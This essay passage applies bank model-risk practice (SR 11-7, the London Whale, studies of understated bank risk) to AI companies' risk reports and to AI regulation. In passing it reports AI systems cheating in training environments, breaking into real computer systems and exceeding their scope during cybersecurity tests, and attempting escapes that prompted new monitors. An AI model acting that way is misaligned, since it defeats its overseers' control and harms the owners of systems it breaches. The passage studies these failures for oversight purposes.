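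This suggests a general rule that an input belongs in at least the same tier as any conclusion that would fail without it. Under this rule, a validator would have read the survey before anyone answered it. Adding an answer option for chances below 1% would have taken minutes then, but once people had answered, Anthropic would have had to run the survey again.

An entry can also move to a lower tier. By May, METR's own tests and months of public use supported the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, so the conclusion no longer depended on the survey. A new survey about an unreleased system would start in the top tier again, because there would be no public use to learn from.

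### How tiers differ from capability thresholds

Companies already rank AI systems by capability in their safety frameworks. Tiering ranks the risk models that companies use to judge those systems. A system can rank low while the risk model used to judge it ranks high, or the reverse.

Suppose a company's tests indicate that a system is below the threshold for helping with biological weapons, so the company does not apply strict filters. If the tests are wrong, the system may help a terrorist. The tests belong in the top tier because the company is relying on them to treat the system as safe. Now suppose the company applies the filters anyway, as a precaution. If the tests are wrong in this case, the main harm is that some biologists can't get help with legitimate work. The tests can move down a tier, and the company's estimate of how well the filters work becomes the more important model.

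Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic treats this as an early warning of AI systems improving themselves so quickly that a year's progress is equivalent to a scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times. METR thinks the July systems had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Since everyone is looking at the same systems, the disagreement is about the model used to estimate the pace.

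Changing a threshold can also make an old check less useful. Since February, Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to thezvi, the new weapons threshold depends only on whether a system can substitute for scarce human experts. A test that validators approved under the old wording may not show whether a system meets the new threshold, so when a threshold changes, the company should review every inventory entry that mentions it.

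### If every model is in the top tier

Tiering reduces a bank's work because most of its models could not ruin it. An AI company's risk models are about catastrophes, so a sceptic could say that they would all get the highest scores for exposure and purpose, and the company would learn nothing from the ranking.

This is a fair objection to ranking whole risk reports, but a weaker one to ranking their parts, because some parts could be wrong without affecting the conclusion. Even among top-tier models, the company can start with the checks that reduce the risk most for the effort.

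Suppose the misalignment argument has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk of catastrophe would be 5% if it had one. The argument then contributes one percentage point to the total risk. Suppose the figures for the survey are 40% and 0.5%, so it contributes 0.2 points. A proper check would halve the chance of a flaw in either, but would take a reviewer 25 weeks for the argument and one week for the survey. Checking the argument therefore removes 0.02 points per week, and checking the survey removes 0.1. The company should check the survey first, even though the argument contributes more risk.

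Such figures would be rough guesses. Tiering also can't make up for a lack of reviewers. If a company has ten top-tier models and only enough reviewers to validate four, it is relying on six unvalidated models. It has to hire more reviewers or rely less on those six.

### Owners who rate their own models

The person who built a risk model is a natural choice to score it, because they usually know the most about it. They also have a reason to score it low, since a high score brings validators, awkward questions and perhaps a delay. thezvi expects AI companies to give in to a similar temptation when a system crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, by changing the threshold or finding some other way to ignore it.

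Something similar happened with Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which a system practises during reinforcement learning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty environments, such as those in which a system can score well by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, and some of the warnings probably were false. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

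A company could do the same for tiers by putting every new risk model in the top tier at first. To move it down, the owner would have to persuade someone outside the team, who would record the reason. Validators could also check a random sample of the bottom tier. If they examined 20 of its 200 entries and found three that belonged higher, about 30 of the 200 would probably be misplaced.

### What to do with a weak model

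Banks often have to keep using a model they know is weak, because they can't stop lending while their statisticians build a better one. They have several ways to limit the damage.

The bank could limit its default model to borrowers with steady salaries, since it has little data on anyone else. An AI company can restrict deployment in the same way. According to thezvi, Anthropic first released Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. This is sensible because a company knows least about a system's behaviour when people first start using it.

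**Conservative adjustments.** Banks call a change to a model's output an overlay. The validator who included data from a slump got a default rate of 5% instead of 2%. The bank might not believe the 5% figure but still reserve for 3%, which would raise its reserve from $8 million to $12 million.

For an AI company, the equivalent is a wider safety margin or an earlier threshold. Suppose a company wants to act before AI doubles its pace of research, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true speedup is more than 1.4 times its estimate. If it waits until the estimate reaches 2, it will probably act too late about half the time. To keep the chance of being late to 10%, it has to act when the estimate reaches about 1.4.

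Anthropic's central estimate in July was just under two, so under this rule it would already have acted. It had planned to complete four measures by the time it reached the threshold, including ambitious security research and using AI to analyse logs of all its critical development work. thezvi judges that it was not close to completing them all.

Conservative adjustments can also give false comfort. SR 11-7 warns that choosing an extreme value from a range is not necessarily conservative, because the range may be wrong. Anthropic's estimate for biological weapons may be an example. Its high end is one in 50 per decade, but thezvi would not put the risk that low even without AI. If he is right, a company that plans for the high end has no safety margin.

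A bank can hold extra capital in reserve to absorb losses if a model is wrong. The Basel Committee's 1996 rules for trading models tied the amount to back-testing results. A bank whose model was in the green zone held at least three times its ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier generally rose to 3.4 with five exceedances and to four with ten. The bank had to hold this extra capital even if no one had yet proved the model wrong.

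Money can't make up for a pandemic, so an AI company needs a different kind of reserve. The closest equivalent is a safeguard that the company keeps even though its safety argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5's poor strategic judgement limited how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, but still applied what thezvi calls "draconian" filters to biology. If Anthropic is wrong about the model's judgement, the filters may still prevent a disaster. They can only do so if they are running, and The Next Web's account of the contractor platforms shows that a company can wrongly believe for eleven months that such filters are in place.

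A bank that temporarily approves a model before full validation can attach conditions, such as the deadline SR 11-7 suggested for finishing the validation work. Anthropic did something similar with cybersecurity tests after Claude broke into real computer systems. It let outside testers resume after asking them to follow certain practices. By default, they have to seal the test environment off from the internet and verify this before each evaluation. They also have to tell the AI system what is off limits and run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the AI exceeds its scope.

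A company could also approve a risk report this way. The approval might cover two named systems for three months and end early if the company trained a more capable system.

**Withdrawal.** A bank can stop using a model, but it needs a replacement. If its trading model is bad enough, regulators can make it use their standard formula for calculating capital, which often requires the bank to hold more. AI companies have no such formula to fall back on. In August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of automated research because its clearest tests had become too easy, but it still rated the risk "low".

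A stricter fallback would be to assume that a system has the dangerous ability until a better test shows otherwise, which would often mean delay. OpenAI did something close to this in August when it slowed the release of a system called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

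In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, withdrew them, and brought them back only after fixing them. It could treat the tests behind its risk ratings the same way.

Limits can slow a company down and also make it less safe. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased systems. The pause prevented further accidents in those tests but also removed one source of evidence about what the systems could do. A company should therefore be more cautious about releasing systems whose tests it has paused.

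### The change from "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". An earlier assessment had called the risk very low but higher than before. The August change followed the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic raised the rating mainly because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old one.

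In banking terms, this was an overlay. Anthropic kept its risk model and adjusted the output to allow for the chance that the model was wrong. thezvi disagrees with several of Anthropic's arguments but thinks the uncertainty justified at least this adjustment, and would lean towards "medium".

The adjustment was smaller than it looks, because the "low" rating for deliberately engineered misalignment already ruled out a total of "very low".

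A general allowance also doesn't show where the problem is. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Those audits are part of the evidence for Claims 3 and 4, which concern misalignment that nobody has found. A bank that found such a fault would try to repair or recalibrate that part of the model, as well as adding a margin to the result. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that a system can't solve without going out of bounds. These tests are more useful than the new rating because they could help the company catch the same problem next time.

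A limit that followed from the rating itself is harder to find. Anthropic's statement that it had no plans to release Model 2 may not have been one, because the company told Axios that Model 2 was among the exploratory systems it routinely trains without intending to release them. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data. Axios also reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

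Anthropic did pause some of its work that month. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it had stopped training unreleased systems for several weeks, and that OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks. Anthropic's narrower account is that it paused the higher-risk training environments for those systems while it built a tool to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents.

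These limits were real, and some were probably expensive, but Anthropic presented them as a response to the incidents. It would presumably have taken the same steps if it had left the rating at "very low". The incidents led to both the rating and the pauses, and there is no sign that either led to the other.

A company can discover that a risk model is weak before anything goes wrong, as happened when METR criticized the staff survey. If only incidents lead to limits, the company can then carry on as before until it has an accident.

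Suppose that "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%. The expected harm has then risen tenfold, yet Anthropic still concluded in August that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks. That could be correct if the benefits were very large to begin with, or the rating may have little influence on what the company does. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic stated in advance what it would do at each level, and thezvi asks for such if-then commitments.

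Anthropic has set such conditions for its own staff. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. A similar rule for the misalignment rating might forbid wide internal use of any system more capable than Model 2 until Anthropic's audits had caught, for example, nine in ten systems that its staff had secretly trained to misbehave.

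## How well the discipline has worked in banks

Nine months after US regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk model through its own validation process. The model halved the reported risk of an office that went on to lose about $6.2 billion. This well-documented validation failure is known as the "London Whale" affair, after the nickname of a London trader who took enormous positions. Statistical studies of many more banks give some idea of how often banks' models understate risk, though the studies were not designed to test SR 11-7.

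### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Investigators for the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that this portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value in the first three months of 2012.

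In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk rose so much that the whole bank exceeded its limit of $125 million for several days. The system was working up to this point, because the breach alerted senior managers. They then temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for its new model. When the bank switched models at the end of the month, the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

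A better model can legitimately give a lower figure, and the office believed the old model overstated its risk. But the reviewers should have asked exactly what caused a drop of half.

A January 2013 report by JPMorgan's own task force describes failures at almost every stage. The analyst who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model and had little help. An employee who ran the calculations reported to him, so anyone who found a mistake would have had to take it to the person who had made it. The traders' side pressed the bank's Model Review Group, which was supposed to validate the model independently, to finish quickly. The group did only limited back-testing and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and therefore presumably more accurate.

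The reviewers noticed that staff ran the model through a chain of spreadsheets, copying and pasting figures by hand, and that this was error-prone. They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The office never did, and nobody required it to. When an error turned up, staff treated it as a one-off and did not look for others.

The most important of the other errors was in a formula for how much certain market rates had changed. The spreadsheet should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. If a rate rose from 100 to 120, the spreadsheet gave 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%, instead of 20 ÷ 110, or about 18%. Halving every change made the market look half as volatile as it was. The task force thought this had probably lowered the value-at-risk, but could not establish when the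 error had entered the spreadsheet. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in January came from the error and how much from the model's design.

In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Even the higher figure was far below the eventual loss, which built up over months. The old model would have been useful mainly as a warning, because the office would have stayed over its limit and someone would have had to keep justifying the breach.

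The Senate investigators also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. In February, a separate JPMorgan risk measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage" before anyone had shown what was wrong with it. The projection turned out to be close to the actual loss, though partly by luck.

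The people who should have intervened were in a weak position. The office's risk committee seldom met, its chief risk officer was new to the job, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as "poor", and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. The Senate investigators also criticised the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to follow up the breaches or question the new model.

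JPMorgan's investigation of itself was also not fully independent. A companion review concluded that the bank's practices had not fallen below the standard required of directors. Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Fortune (*JPMorgan's London Whale review*, 2013) that hiring outside law firms did not make the reports less biased if JPMorgan's employees directed the work. He also thought the review should have explained how the bank came to dismantle the risk models that were meant to protect it. His complaint applies more strongly to the conclusions about directors than to the task force's account of the model, which is so unflattering that it is hard to see what the bank was hiding there.

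JPMorgan had most of the parts of model risk management in January 2012, including a validation team, limits, and an approval with conditions. The validators found the weak point, the manual spreadsheets, before the large losses, but they lacked either the authority or the will to block the model until someone fixed it. It would have helped to have a simple rule that when a new model lowers the reported risk, the bank keeps applying the old limit to the old model's figure until someone outside the business unit has explained the difference. An AI company could do the same when it changes its tests and its risk rating falls.

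Something similar happened ten years later at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Its internal model showed more interest-rate risk than the bank's policy allowed. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which lowered its reported risk. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the change was poorly supported and did not reduce the actual risk.

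### Do banks' own models understate risk?

We can't judge how common the problem is from a couple of disasters. Economists have been able to study it because international rules let many banks use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they need. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital and lend more with what it has. Economists can therefore check whether banks that gain more from low estimates tend to report lower ones.

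Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where regulators began to let banks use their own credit risk models in 2007. Participating banks moved their loans over in stages, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed official weights. This let the economists compare the two groups within each bank, without mistaking differences between banks for effects of the models.

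In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than the rates that followed. That is a large error for a bank that expects 2% of its loans to default, since a true rate of 3% would make its losses 50% higher than expected.

Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, even though the models rated them as safer. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the lending officers knew they were riskier while the bank reported a lower risk to its regulator. The understatement therefore probably wasn't just a failure to foresee the financial crisis, which began soon after the reform. The understatement was also greater at banks that had more to gain from understating risk.

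*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk that different banks in the United States reported for the same borrower. It used syndicated loans, in which several banks each lend part of the total. Because the borrower is the same, if one bank puts the chance of default at 1% and another at 2%, the difference must come from the banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Individual banks also reported lower risk when they had less capital, so the pattern was not only due to some banks always being more optimistic.

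In the 2014 version of their paper, Plosser and Santos estimated the gap in default probability across a bank's portfolio at up to one percentage point. They calculated that this could raise a typical loan portfolio's main capital ratio by as much as a third. For example, a bank with $9 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted loans has a ratio of 9%. If lower default estimates shrink the weighted total to $75 billion, the ratio rises to 12%, even though the bank has raised no money and its loans are no safer.

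A difference between two estimates does not prove that the lower one is wrong, so Plosser and Santos also looked at the interest rates on the loans. Estimates from low-capital banks explained those rates less well than estimates from high-capital banks did, which indicates that they contained less information about the borrower. The bias was also larger for big, risky and opaque loans. An outsider would find it hardest to show that an estimate is too low when the loan is opaque.

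Trading models have a similar problem. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often trading losses at banks in the United States, Canada and Europe exceeded the banks' own value-at-risk from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its value-at-risk substantially more often in the following quarter. The paper's first draft estimated that a fall of one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, led to three times as many exceedances. A correct 99% model should produce about 0.6 exceedances a quarter, so tripling that would mean nearly two.

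Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty. They cause losses, which reduce a bank's capital, and if the turbulence continues, more exceedances follow. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of understating risk jumps. Turbulence should affect banks similarly on both sides of that point, but banks trying to save capital would behave differently on each side. The banks' behaviour around that point supported the explanation that they were understating risk to save capital.

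The research also found that banks understated their risk more when they had larger trading operations and when the financial system as a whole was under stress. The researchers' summary, *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), concludes that banks' own risk figures are least informative when accurate figures matter most.

Sizova later collected a larger data set than Begley and colleagues had and also found that banks underreport their risk. Changes to the banks' models seemed only to make the banks look safer than they were, much as JPMorgan's new model had. Banks may be able to do this without breaking any rules, because regulators let them choose how to simulate market movements and how many years of data to use. Other hand-collected data indicate that banks with less capital tend to choose the less conservative methods.

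None of this research directly tests SR 11-7. The German banks were never subject to it, and the trading study mostly covers years before it. But banks generally had to validate these models to get their regulators' permission to use them to calculate capital requirements, and the bias remained despite both the validation and the approval.

### When accepted models disagree

Even a bank that doesn't want to understate its risk has to choose among several respectable models. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) measures model risk by how much such models disagree. The measure is the highest risk estimate the models give for the same portfolio, divided by the lowest. A ratio of one means the models agree, and a ratio of three means a bank could report a third as much risk by choosing a different model.

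The comparison covered six common methods. Historical simulation replays past market movements. Two methods average recent volatility, and one of them gives more weight to the latest days. Two are versions of GARCH, which accounts for the tendency of calm and turbulent days to cluster. The last uses extreme value theory, which concentrates on the largest losses.

The ratio was close to one in calm markets, and Danielsson and colleagues describe the model risk in those periods as typically negligible. During crises, the ratio often exceeded 10 under the Basel rules then in force, according to *Model risk*, a VoxEU column on the same research.

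A simplified example shows why the models' estimates diverge. Suppose a $1 billion portfolio normally moves by about 1% a day. One model averages the last 1,000 days equally. Another gives the latest day a weight of 6% and each earlier day slightly less than the one after it. Both put the 99% value-at-risk at about $23 million. Then the market moves by 5% a day for five days. The first model's estimate rises only to $25 million, because five days out of 1,000 have little effect on its average. The second model's estimate rises to $63 million.

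Nobody can tell at that moment which figure is better. The $63 million figure is too high if the market calms down the next day, and $25 million is far too low if the turbulence continues. Danielsson and colleagues likewise found no obvious way to identify the best method during a crisis. A bank under pressure can therefore defend the lowest estimate in good faith, which helps explain how the understatement in the other studies could pass a validator's review.

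A ratio close to one can also be misleading, because models fitted to the same calm decade will give similar estimates and may all be wrong about the next crisis. Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the models*, argues that such models are useful for frequent small losses but not for the rare events that threaten the whole financial system. He complains that people seem to care more about having a number than about whether it is correct.

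JPMorgan's experience shows that large trading losses are much more common than a bell curve implies. *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps* reports that the bank lost more than its regulatory value-at-risk on two days in the fourth quarter of 2024. One loss was 108% of the estimate and the other was 262%. A correct model would produce at least two such breaches in a quarter about 13% of the time, so their number is not alarming, but the size of the larger loss is more surprising. If daily results followed a bell curve, a bank with a correct 99% value-at-risk should see a loss that big about once in seven million years. JPMorgan had reported one of the same relative size less than five years earlier, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

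Regulators want banks to assess this kind of model risk, but Boucher, Danielsson and colleagues note in *Risk models-at-risk* (2014) that there is no accepted way to calculate it. They propose using a model's past errors to correct its forecasts. For example, if losses exceeded a 99% value-at-risk on 2% of past days, the bank would raise its estimates until losses would have exceeded them on only 1% of those days. This method requires a long record of outcomes, which AI companies do not have for catastrophes.

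The ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate requires no track record, so an AI company could use it now. METR came close to doing this when it varied its assumptions about how fast Anthropic's systems were improving and got speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, a ratio of about 2.6. But the ratio depends on how one expresses the speedup. Those same estimates are increases of 10% and 190% over the old pace, which differ by a factor of 19. A company would therefore have to choose the measure before seeing the answers. It could then give several teams the same evidence, ask each for a probability of catastrophe, and publish the highest and the lowest.

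### What banks do now

A 2026 benchmarking survey of 44 banks, 15 years after SR 11-7, found that the number of models per bank varies widely. Some model risk teams, including at least one at a large regional bank, oversee only 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. If validating a model took two person-weeks on average, validating even 2,500 models would take about 110 people a year.

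Banks told the survey's organisers that they review their lower-risk models too much and that the workload is stretching their validation teams. Tiering was supposed to prevent this. Banks may over-review because an examiner can easily criticise them for a missing review, while nobody criticises them for an unnecessary one. If so, the looser US guidance of April 2026 may free some validators for more important work. Most of the banks expect supervisors' scrutiny to ease in the United States and tighten in Europe.

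The survey results are more worrying for top-tier models. Banks are generally good at validating models before use, but many have no documented plan for what to do if a top-tier model fails. When a model breaches its performance limits, even some large lenders decide case by case whom to tell and what to do. JPMorgan's managers were in a similar position in January 2012, when they broke a limit and then raised it.

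Validation before use can also be shallow. Some validators rebuild the developer's model, confirm the same results, and check that it still ranks borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest. If a recession doubles every borrower's chance of default, the ranking stays the same and the model passes, although every probability it produces is half what it should be. Validators would find the problem only if they compared predicted default rates with actual ones as conditions changed.

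Model risk teams are also taking on more AI work without more resources. A third of the banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, and few formally test whether the people assigned to supervise these models would catch a mistake. The banks reported this themselves, and because their answers cover only procedures, we can't tell from them whether banks with better procedures have more accurate models.

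### Would losses have been worse without it?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of SR 11-7 on model errors or bank losses. The guidance applied to every bank the agencies supervised, so there was no obvious comparison group. It also came at the same time as higher capital requirements and new stress tests, which could have reduced losses by themselves. Errors that validators catch before a bank uses a model cause no losses, so they don't appear in loss data.

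Some indirect evidence suggests that the regime does good. JPMorgan's reviewers identified the spreadsheets as a weakness, which a bank with no validation team might not have done. In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to correct failings that included inadequate development and implementation of its models, and that September US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million. These penalties came after the loss, but they gave other banks a reason to take validation more seriously.

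Back-testing can also lead to capital penalties. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* (2025) reports that JPMorgan had to hold extra capital after its losses exceeded its value-at-risk. It is unclear whether such a penalty makes a bank take less risk. JPMorgan's trading assets reached a record $888 billion that June, and all six of the largest US banks had increased their trading positions to raise profits.

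One reading of all this is that model risk management fails where the incentive to understate risk is strong. The best evidence is that, in the three studies of banks' own estimates, the understatement grows with what the bank gains from a low estimate. In the syndicated loans, it is also worst where outsiders can check least. If bankers were simply bad at modelling, their errors should have little to do with what they gain. The London Whale and Silicon Valley Bank cases also fit this reading, since each bank changed a model when it was over a limit.

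It is also plausible that the discipline catches many ordinary mistakes and that losses would have been worse without it. The studies don't contradict this more favourable reading. An error of one percentage point in a default rate is serious, but without checks the error might have been two points. Well-capitalised banks' estimates also contained more information than weak banks' did, so models can be reasonably good when a bank has less reason to distort them.

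A validator can be good at finding honest mistakes but still give in to a trader who wants a lower risk estimate. The evidence that incentives distort banks' risk estimates is much stronger than the evidence that validation catches mistakes. Economists have measured the effect of incentives in several countries, whereas the benefit of validation is mostly inferred from how the process ought to work.

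Behn and colleagues conclude that regulators should use simpler, more transparent rules instead of adding complexity to a system based on banks' own models. A fixed rule is cruder, since it may treat a safe loan and a risky one alike, but a bank can't lower its capital requirement by adjusting an assumption. The study's data support this conclusion for capital requirements, where fixed rules already existed and the researchers could compare them with banks' models. The data do not show that banks should stop validating the models they use to run their business.

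The April 2026 guidance may make a better test possible, because it is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Economists could check whether forecasts at banks just below that line become less accurate after the change, relative to forecasts at banks just above it. The comparison would be imperfect, because few banks are close to the line and the rules have loosened for the larger ones too. It might also take years, since a forecast of defaults that is too low can look accurate until the next recession.

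## Who could require this of AI companies

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 is binding, but the agencies that wrote them have other powers over banks. Examiners can inspect a bank's records, capital rules can make a bad model expensive, and a bank that behaves unsafely can lose its licence. AI companies face few of these pressures. The laws that apply to them mostly concern testing AI systems and keeping published promises, with little on checking the risk model.

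### What stands behind the banking guidance

Suppose an examiner visits the bank that expects 2% of its mortgages to default. She can read the validator's report and the data behind the forecast, and the bank can't black out the parts it considers commercially secret. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. If the forecast has led to unsafe lending, her agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove the managers responsible. In an extreme case, the government can end the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

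Capital rules put pressure on a bank earlier, through the extra capital it generally has to hold after poor back-testing results.

These powers only help if supervisors use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time.

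An AI company in the United States needs no licence to train or release a system. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, but the stricter proposals have since failed, and the laws that passed mostly match what companies were already doing, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute. No law makes a company hold more money when its risk estimates turn out to be wrong. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests systems before release, but only under voluntary agreements with five companies.

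The federal government can still act suddenly. In June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable systems. But export controls are a national security tool, and officials can use them without checking whether a company's risk model is sound.

The European Commission's AI Office has more of a supervisor's powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test a system or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the system. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

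American fines are much smaller. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows up to $1 million per violation and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these developers, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about eleven days' revenue.

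### What the rules make companies check

Finding a flaw like the one in Anthropic's staff survey, where the answer options were too coarse to support the rating, requires someone to check the reasoning behind the rating. Testing the AI system and auditing the company's procedures could both miss it.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models comes closest to requiring this. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to build risk models using at least state-of-the-art methods and to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words. They also have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions resemble the expiry condition in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched.

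The code also requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. Internal assurance is required, but external assurance only "as appropriate". A head of internal audit could read this duty broadly and ask how a survey answer became a risk rating, or read it narrowly and sign off after confirming only that a procedure existed.

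The duty to have outsiders test the AI system is firmer, but it has exceptions. CSIS explains that a company can skip the outside evaluator if its system is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company can't find adequate experts. Industry argued that even with these exceptions, the duty went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that can't find experts is understandable, but it makes the duty weakest where reviewers are scarce.

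California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before release and how it uses outside assessors, but a company that uses none can comply by saying so. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

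SB 53 also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition therefore applies to a company that hides a worse estimate, but mostly not to one that honestly relies on a bad risk model. Outside reviews could make the exception harder to use. If a reviewer has shown that the evidence cannot support a rating and the company repeats the rating unchanged, a court might doubt that the statement was reasonable.

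Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this too weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without compulsory outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own practices and having government bodies verify their claims. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

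New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach. Its first version required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. The act creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. That makes the office a natural place to try banks' methods on AI companies, though the act does not require companies to have their risk models validated.

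Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law otherwise closely follows those in California and New York (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the audits start in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

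| Rules | Outside tests of the AI system | Checks on the risk model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with exceptions | Internal assurance that risk assessment is adequate | Voluntary to sign; EU can enforce the AI Act behind it |
| California SB 53 | Optional; company discloses its practice | Company describes how it reviews its own assessments | In force |
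| New York RAISE Act | Optional; company discloses its practice | No required outside validation | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Only as far as compliance depends on it | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |

California has also begun to set rules for AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law creates a general duty to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

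### When companies write the standard

Under these state laws, regulators judge a company largely by its own safety framework, so a vague framework is easy to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how much twelve companies had committed to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

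Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. For risk identification, which includes risk modelling, the median was 16%, and a company that combined the best commitments of all twelve would have scored only 47%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, the function that could check whether anyone had validated a risk model.

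The scores measure companies' written commitments, not whether or how well they carried them out. They are also a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Still, the scores suggest which banking practices AI companies could adopt soonest. A framework combining the companies' best commitments would have scored 75% on risk governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while nobody has yet fully worked out how to analyse the risks.

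They also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, and that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. This was before SB 53 took effect, but the law could make the problem worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one. Regulators could prevent this by setting some minimum content, for example by requiring every risk report to name the assumptions on which its conclusion depends.

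### The White House Accord

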